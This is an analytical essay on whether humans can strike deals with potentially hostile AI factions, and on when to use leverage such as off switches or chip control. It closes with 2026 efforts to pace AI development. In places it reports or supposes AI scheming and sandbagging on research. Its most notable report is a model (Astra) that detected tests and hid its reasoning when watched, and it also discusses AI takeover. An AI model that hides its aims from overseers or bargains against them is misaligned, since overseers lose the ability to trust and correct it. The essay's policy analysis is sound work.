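Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an early test of such trades, in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it didn't want to do. In some cases they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude accepted the deal more than 75 percent of the time, and the researchers donated the money. But offering payment changed its behavior no more than letting it take its objection to Fish, who leads Anthropic's model welfare work. The experiment gives later AIs a reason to believe such offers, but it provides little evidence that payment makes an AI cooperate.

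Payment could also encourage the behavior that people want to uncover. Transformer gives the example of a $5,000 reward for each piece of evidence that an AI has schemed. An AI might then scheme and keep the evidence to sell. A developer could avoid this by paying only for misconduct from before it announced the offer, though it would need a way to date the evidence.

### Barriers to a deal

Whether a deal is possible depends on how much both sides would gain, whether the AI believes the humans, and whether the humans believe the AI. Strength in one of these can sometimes offset weakness in another. For example, a better offer can make up for some distrust.

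The gains from a deal may be too small at every stage. While an AI is weak, its developer may be able to control it well enough to get the same work without giving it anything in return. Once it is strong, the developer may have nothing to offer that compares with taking over. If the AI went from weak to strong in two months and the developer needed three months to agree on terms, a deal would always be either unnecessary or too late. A transition of two years would leave plenty of time.

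Human negotiators may also lack the authority to promise what the AI wants. A company can offer its own money and computing power, but it can't commit a government's land or energy, and a government can't reliably bind its successors for a century. An outside laboratory has even less to offer, since it couldn't stop the developer from retraining the AI that made the deal. Governments that took the danger seriously might also object if a company negotiated on its own with an AI that the company knew was hostile.

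The AI may doubt that the offer is real. Developers often place AIs in invented situations to see how they behave, and they can train false beliefs into them. Alexa Pan, who studies such deals at Redwood Research, told Transformer that developers have a particular incentive to trick AIs into revealing their misalignment. Lukas Finnveden of Redwood Research, with Mia Taylor and Max Dalton, has proposed that AI companies adopt honesty policies. Companies would mark real offers with a tag they never used in a deception, and they would compensate AIs they had deceived in safety tests. A strict ban on lying to AIs would rule out many existing tests, so companies would have to choose which kinds of deception to give up.

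An AI that admits to hostile goals also takes a risk that people do not. Even if talks fail, its developer now knows about those goals and can retrain the AI or keep it out of use. Redwood Research suggests promising the AI compensation for taking this risk, or giving it technical guarantees that its thoughts during the negotiation will stay private.

Humans may not know whom they are dealing with, because a company can run thousands of copies of one AI, and one copy may not know what another has agreed to. To address this, Redwood Research prefers training the AI on documents about the deal, so that every copy knows the terms. Even then, an AI could accept payment for its best research while holding some of it back. It might work honestly if it thought future tools could expose the deception, but an AI skilled enough to do the research might also know how little its overseers could check.

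### What could bind a stronger AI

Patell and Guest distinguish promises that carry a penalty if broken from foreclosure guarantees, which are steps that would make breaking a promise difficult or impossible. To bind a faction that expects to win everything, a penalty would have to be larger than everything it could win, and people would still have to be able to impose it. Foreclosure guarantees don't depend on later punishment.

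A faction could gain by accepting such limits. In the two-year example, suppose the AI gave people control of some of the chips it would need to grow, so that the human chance of winning fell only to 0.5. Humans would then keep the peace if they got 0.9 this year and 0.4 next year. The AI would get 0.1 and 0.6, a total of 0.7, instead of the 0.5 it expected from a showdown. But people would have to be able to check the limit, and the AI would have to be unable to remove it. Physical control of the machines could meet both conditions, but a software rule that the AI maintained would not, because the AI could later change it.

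A rival faction could guarantee another faction's promise to people if it feared what that faction would do with the gains from breaking it. Suppose faction A could gain 30 units by breaking its promise, and faction B would lose 20 if A did. B has a reason to threaten punishment, but A could offer B 25 to stand aside, leaving both better off. The guarantee is safe from such a bribe only if B would lose more than A could gain. It would also end if B collapsed, or if B became strong enough to do without people and made the same calculation as A.

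Mohseni argues that a law that still protected people after they had lost all leverage would need either a second AI to enforce it or a constraint inside the AI it governed. If a second AI enforced the law, people would have to rely on that AI's goals, much as they would have relied on the first AI's promise. A constraint inside the AI would be a form of alignment and would need no enforcer, but to trust it, people would have to be able to verify that it existed and that the AI would pass it on to its successors.

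## Whether to use leverage early or keep it

People who control something an AI faction needs can bargain with it now or wait. Waiting weakens their position, since the faction may find a substitute, but it also gives them time to learn which faction keeps its word, what terms to ask for and how to check that the other side complies. The right time to bargain depends on whether they lose leverage faster than they learn these things.

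### Decay against learning

Suppose people can use a piece of leverage only once. Its value at time t is the strength it still has, multiplied by the chance that they choose the bargain well and the AI keeps it. If the half-life is h years, the remaining strength is 2^(−t/h). For the chance, take 1 − 0.5e^(−t), with t in years. This formula is invented and rests on no data. It starts at 50 percent, reaches 82 percent after one year and 93 percent after two, and then levels off. The value is

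2^(−t/h) × (1 − 0.5e^(−t)).

People should wait while the chance grows at a faster percentage rate than the leverage decays, and then act. The chance grows at 100 percent a year at first. Leverage with a half-life of six months decays at 139 percent a year, so people should use it at once. (These are continuous rates, so a decay rate above 100 percent does not mean that the leverage is gone within a year.) Leverage with a half-life of five years decays at only 14 percent a year, so people should wait about 1.4 years, until the chance's growth slows to that rate.

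| Half-life | Best time to use it | Value if people use it at once | Value at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | At once | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 year | After about 2 months | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 5 years | After 1.4 years | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 15 years | After 2.4 years | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 50 years | After 3.6 years | 0.50 | 0.94 |

A value of 1 would mean full strength and a bargain certain to succeed. The half-life matters much more when it is short. Increasing it from five years to fifty adds only about two years to the wait, because by then people have learned most of what they can learn by waiting.

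The best time to bargain therefore depends on the contribution. By the rough half-lives estimated earlier, engineers who do AI research might have about a year before their bargaining value halves, which would mean waiting two months at most. Repair crews, with an estimated half-life of 5 to 50 years, should wait 1.4 to 3.6 years. A single bargain covering everything would come too late for some contributions and too early for others. If people had two equally strong pieces of leverage, with half-lives of six months and five years, and had to use both in the same deal, the best time would be after about two and a half months. The average value would be 0.51, compared with 0.61 if they used each at its own best time.

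The answer also depends on how much people know at the start. If a bargain made today had only a 20 percent chance of being good, even the six-month leverage would be worth holding for about four months, and the five-year leverage for 1.9 years. If the chance were 80 percent, the five-year leverage would be worth holding for six months.

Slower learning lengthens the wait only up to a point. For the five-year leverage, the wait falls from 1.4 years to 1.0 if people learn twice as fast, because they are ready sooner, and rises to 1.7 if they learn half as fast. But if they learn only a tenth as fast, they should act at once, since they would lose strength faster than they gained judgment. Needing more time to study is therefore a good reason to wait only if the study is making enough progress.

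Waiting may not help people use their leverage better. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning after being told that someone was reading it. If AIs get better at hiding their aims faster than people get better at detecting them, waiting would reduce both people's leverage and their chance of using it well.

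The AI may also become less likely to keep the bargain, because a side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms. If the chance that it keeps the bargain dropped by a tenth each year, the wait for the five-year leverage would shorten from 1.4 years to 0.9.

Some leverage disappears in a day instead of fading, as command of weapons might. If people face a 20 percent chance each year of losing it, the same formula gives a wait of about one year. If they knew when they would lose it, they should keep it until just before then, but nobody is likely to know.

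### Reasons to bargain early

The power to halt development is the clearest case of leverage that humans can lose by waiting, because a developer can decline to train the next model but nobody can undo the training of an AI that has already escaped control. Mohseni therefore advises that, while a halt is still possible, humans build mechanisms that commit AI to future terms. Mohseni thinks humans should use their leverage mainly to gain time for that work and for checking whether AIs are aligned.

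Some agreements are also possible only while neither side knows who will win. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI, compares them to insurance in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). A homeowner has to buy insurance before lightning strikes the house. In the paper's main example, the United States and China consider a deal while each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1.

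Both countries value proportional rather than absolute gains in resources, which makes them averse to risk. On this assumption, the gamble is worth no more to either than a guaranteed 100 units. Any split that gives each country more than 100 units is better for both than racing, so 9,800 of the 10,000 units are a surplus to divide between them.

The surplus from a deal shrinks as one side becomes more likely to win. It is 98 percent of the total at even odds, 60 percent when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, 37 percent at 95 percent and 9 percent at 99 percent. Both sides would accept an even split only while each has at least about an 8 percent chance of winning.

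Waiting reduces the surplus on average, even when the news is as likely to help the weaker side as to hurt it. Suppose the leader's chance is 90 percent today, and in a year it will be either 81 or 99 percent, with equal probability. On Forethought's formula, the surplus today is about 6,000 units. It would rise to about 8,300 in the first case and fall to about 900 in the second, for an average of about 4,600. The leader may still prefer to wait, because its prospects without a deal improve on average. But the weaker side can offer it a larger share now, drawn from the surplus that delay would destroy.

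Forethought's deals are between great powers or between individuals, and an AI faction may not be risk-averse. An AI that valued every unit equally would want about 9,000 units to give up a 90 percent chance of winning, leaving a surplus of about 1,000. After the same year of news, the average surplus would still be about 1,000, so waiting would lose almost nothing. This argument for early deals therefore depends on the AI having diminishing returns, as does the hope of satisfying an AI with a small share.

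A deal made under uncertainty also runs into the commitment problem once one side has pulled ahead. Forethought suggests that each side could keep a way to disable the other, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did by limiting defenses against nuclear missiles. They could also build AI systems that would punish a breach even if whoever installed them objected, or a joint force that neither side controlled. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not. The problem is harder between humans and an AI faction, because humans would have to trust an AI to enforce the deal or keep up with the faction's growth themselves.

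### Reasons to hold back

The formula treats leverage as something people use once, which is misleading for threats. A threat to cut a data center's power can deter the faction year after year. If people carry it out, they lose the data center's services, and the faction no longer has a reason to behave unless it has something else at risk. Suppose the faction could gain 6 units each year by breaking an agreement and would lose 10 if people cut the power. The threat prevents a breach every year, as long as people keep the switch working and the faction believes they would use it.

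People may also back the wrong side. As a swing ally, they can decide the outcome only once, and the winner may not need them again. If they can't yet tell which faction would keep its promises, staying uncommitted keeps both factions competing for their support until one can win alone. They can therefore wait while the factions are closely matched, but not when the stronger one is nearing a majority.

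An early deal can be bad even when the other side keeps it. Forethought's example is Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold almost at once for trivial sums, and a few insiders became very rich. People who have never seen what an automated economy can produce could sell their claims on it for as little, and if they could no longer earn much by working, they would have no way to recover.

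Forethought proposes two safeguards to limit the damage. Nobody could commit more than, say, 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. The parties could also agree to void a deal if a future AI model they had chosen together judged it badly conceived, given what they could have known when they signed. The second safeguard would be risky in a bargain with an AI faction, which would have a strong incentive to influence that model.

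The case for waiting is strongest when people are about to hand over control, since they may never get it back. Suppose people would gain 10 units from giving an AI command of a power grid if the AI is trustworthy and lose 15 if it is not, and they think it is 70 percent likely to be trustworthy. Handing over the grid now is worth 2.5 on average. Waiting a year to run a test that every trustworthy AI passes would reduce the gain to 8. If the test also caught all untrustworthy AIs, waiting would be worth 5.6 on average, and it would still be better than acting now as long as the test caught more than about 31 percent of them. If a capable AI could easily fool the test, people would do better to hand over the grid now or, if the possible loss were much larger than 15, not to hand it over at all.

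### What people still hold after a bargain

Some uses of leverage leave people with nothing to bargain with next time, and others leave them with almost everything.

| Use | What people still hold afterwards |
|---|---|
| Granting AIs the right to own property | The power to repeal the right, while courts can enforce the repeal |
| Handing over a chip plant or an off switch | Nothing, unless the faction gives it back |
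| Teaching a faction how to run a chip plant | Their labor, but no longer the knowledge |
| Joining one faction in a decisive fight | Whatever the winner chooses to honor |
| Renting out computing by the month | The machines and next month's decision |
| Threatening to cut power if a faction breaks its word | The switch, as long as the faction complies |
| Striking for a week | The ability to strike again, against a faction that now knows how to prepare |

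It is usually better to use leverage in ways that preserve it, but people who keep control of their leverage can still see it weaken. Suppose a faction would lose 40 units if its repair crew left this year, 20 next year and 10 the year after. With a contract renewed every year, the crew could ask for up to 40, then 20, then 10. With a three-year contract signed today, they could ask for up to the same total of 70 in advance. If robots replaced them after one year, they would have earned up to 40 from the yearly contract or 70 from the long one. If the robots never worked and the crew stayed as essential as they are now, the yearly contract would bring in up to 120 over the three years. A long contract paid in advance therefore protects people if their leverage falls faster than they expect, while a short one lets them earn more if it falls more slowly.

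Forethought finds the same weakness in agreements that countries renegotiate in stages. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, which may have made it possible to sign, because nobody knew what the continent's resources were worth. But if one side has pulled ahead by the time of the review, the new terms will reflect that. Both sides know the date in advance, so they may race to be strong by then. If people made a renewable deal with a faction that doubled its output every year, they would still have a choice at each renewal, but the terms offered would get worse each time.

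Small early trades can be worth making for what people learn from them, even when most of the leverage should be kept for later. Suppose people used 5 percent of the five-year leverage on a minor trade and learned as much from it as from a year of watching. The best value they could get would rise from 0.72 to about 0.79, and they would use the rest of the leverage after five months. Both sides would have to be able to complete and check the trade quickly.

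### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

People's attempts in 2026 to influence the pace of AI development targeted companies and governments, not AI factions. They show how quickly people can agree to use leverage together and what they get for it, but not how a faction would respond to pressure.

Until 2026, advocates of AI safety mostly kept their leverage in reserve. In June of that year, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) that many of them, including his own company, had concentrated on measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. He called these measures insufficient and warned that AI could be transformed in the several years Congress can take to act.

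On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They do not ask for a halt. They say the effort is needed because every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The letter had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,171 soon afterwards.

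These employees have the kind of leverage that fades fastest, because AI is taking over AI research before most other work. On the invented numbers above, they should use it almost immediately. But the statement doesn't threaten to stop work, so they made a request without using whatever leverage they had. A strike might have achieved little, since a company could have hired replacements or relied more on its AI. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who could do more by changing their companies' plans than by stopping work.

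Some companies then slowed down for a while. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models the same month. Its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write in *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause hurt the company's competitive position, and that they make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep to comparable standards. Rodriguez writes that OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests on Astra. The testers told the company that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released the model anyway.

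For its next model, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects continue, and the company may extend the delay if its safeguards are not ready in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic is also testing a rule against using a new frontier model to improve its successor for 14 days after training ends.

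A pause helps because people can keep learning while their leverage stops decaying. If all AI progress stopped for six weeks, people would avoid losing about 8 percent of any leverage with a one-year half-life, and in the invented example the chance of a good bargain would rise from 50 to 55 percent. A pause by one company does much less because its rivals carry on. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such close competition explains why companies find it hard to stop for longer, but it doesn't make six weeks a long time to solve the problems that prompted the delay.

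Critics doubt that Anthropic's approach slows anyone. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi argues that the company induces others to race by racing to superintelligence to set a good example on safety.

The government's main step was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, an internal team to check them, and outside audits. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to set minimum standards for internal controls and hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027.

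The government kept nearly all its leverage. It gave up no power to legislate, and the promises it got can't be enforced in court. This would be a sensible first trade if officials use the audits to learn what to demand next, but a poor one if the accord replaces a law while the companies' systems grow harder to control. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

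On 30 November, Amodei and OpenAI's leaders both proposed further limits on AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants a law that would let the government block the training or release of a model without adequate safeguards. It would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. These limits could rise as safety methods improve, with proof of safeguards required at each threshold. Making decisions depend on safeguards fits Mohseni's warning that a rule based on capability alone gives AIs a reason to hide their capabilities.

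David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large companies can absorb the costs and small ones can't. If rules left only two or three developers, a government would have fewer companies to supervise but would find each one harder to refuse. Still, The Business Times reports that the prospects for a law have improved since the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections.

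If the companies meet their dates, the first board reviews under the accord will come about six months after the July letter. Leverage with a six-month half-life would lose half its value in that time, before anyone had used it on an AI. Preparation therefore has to begin well before the best moment to act. If people should use their control of a chip plant after 1.4 years, but need two years to train inspectors, pass a law and install a working switch, they are already late. Preparing doesn't give up any leverage, so the reasons for holding back don't apply to it.
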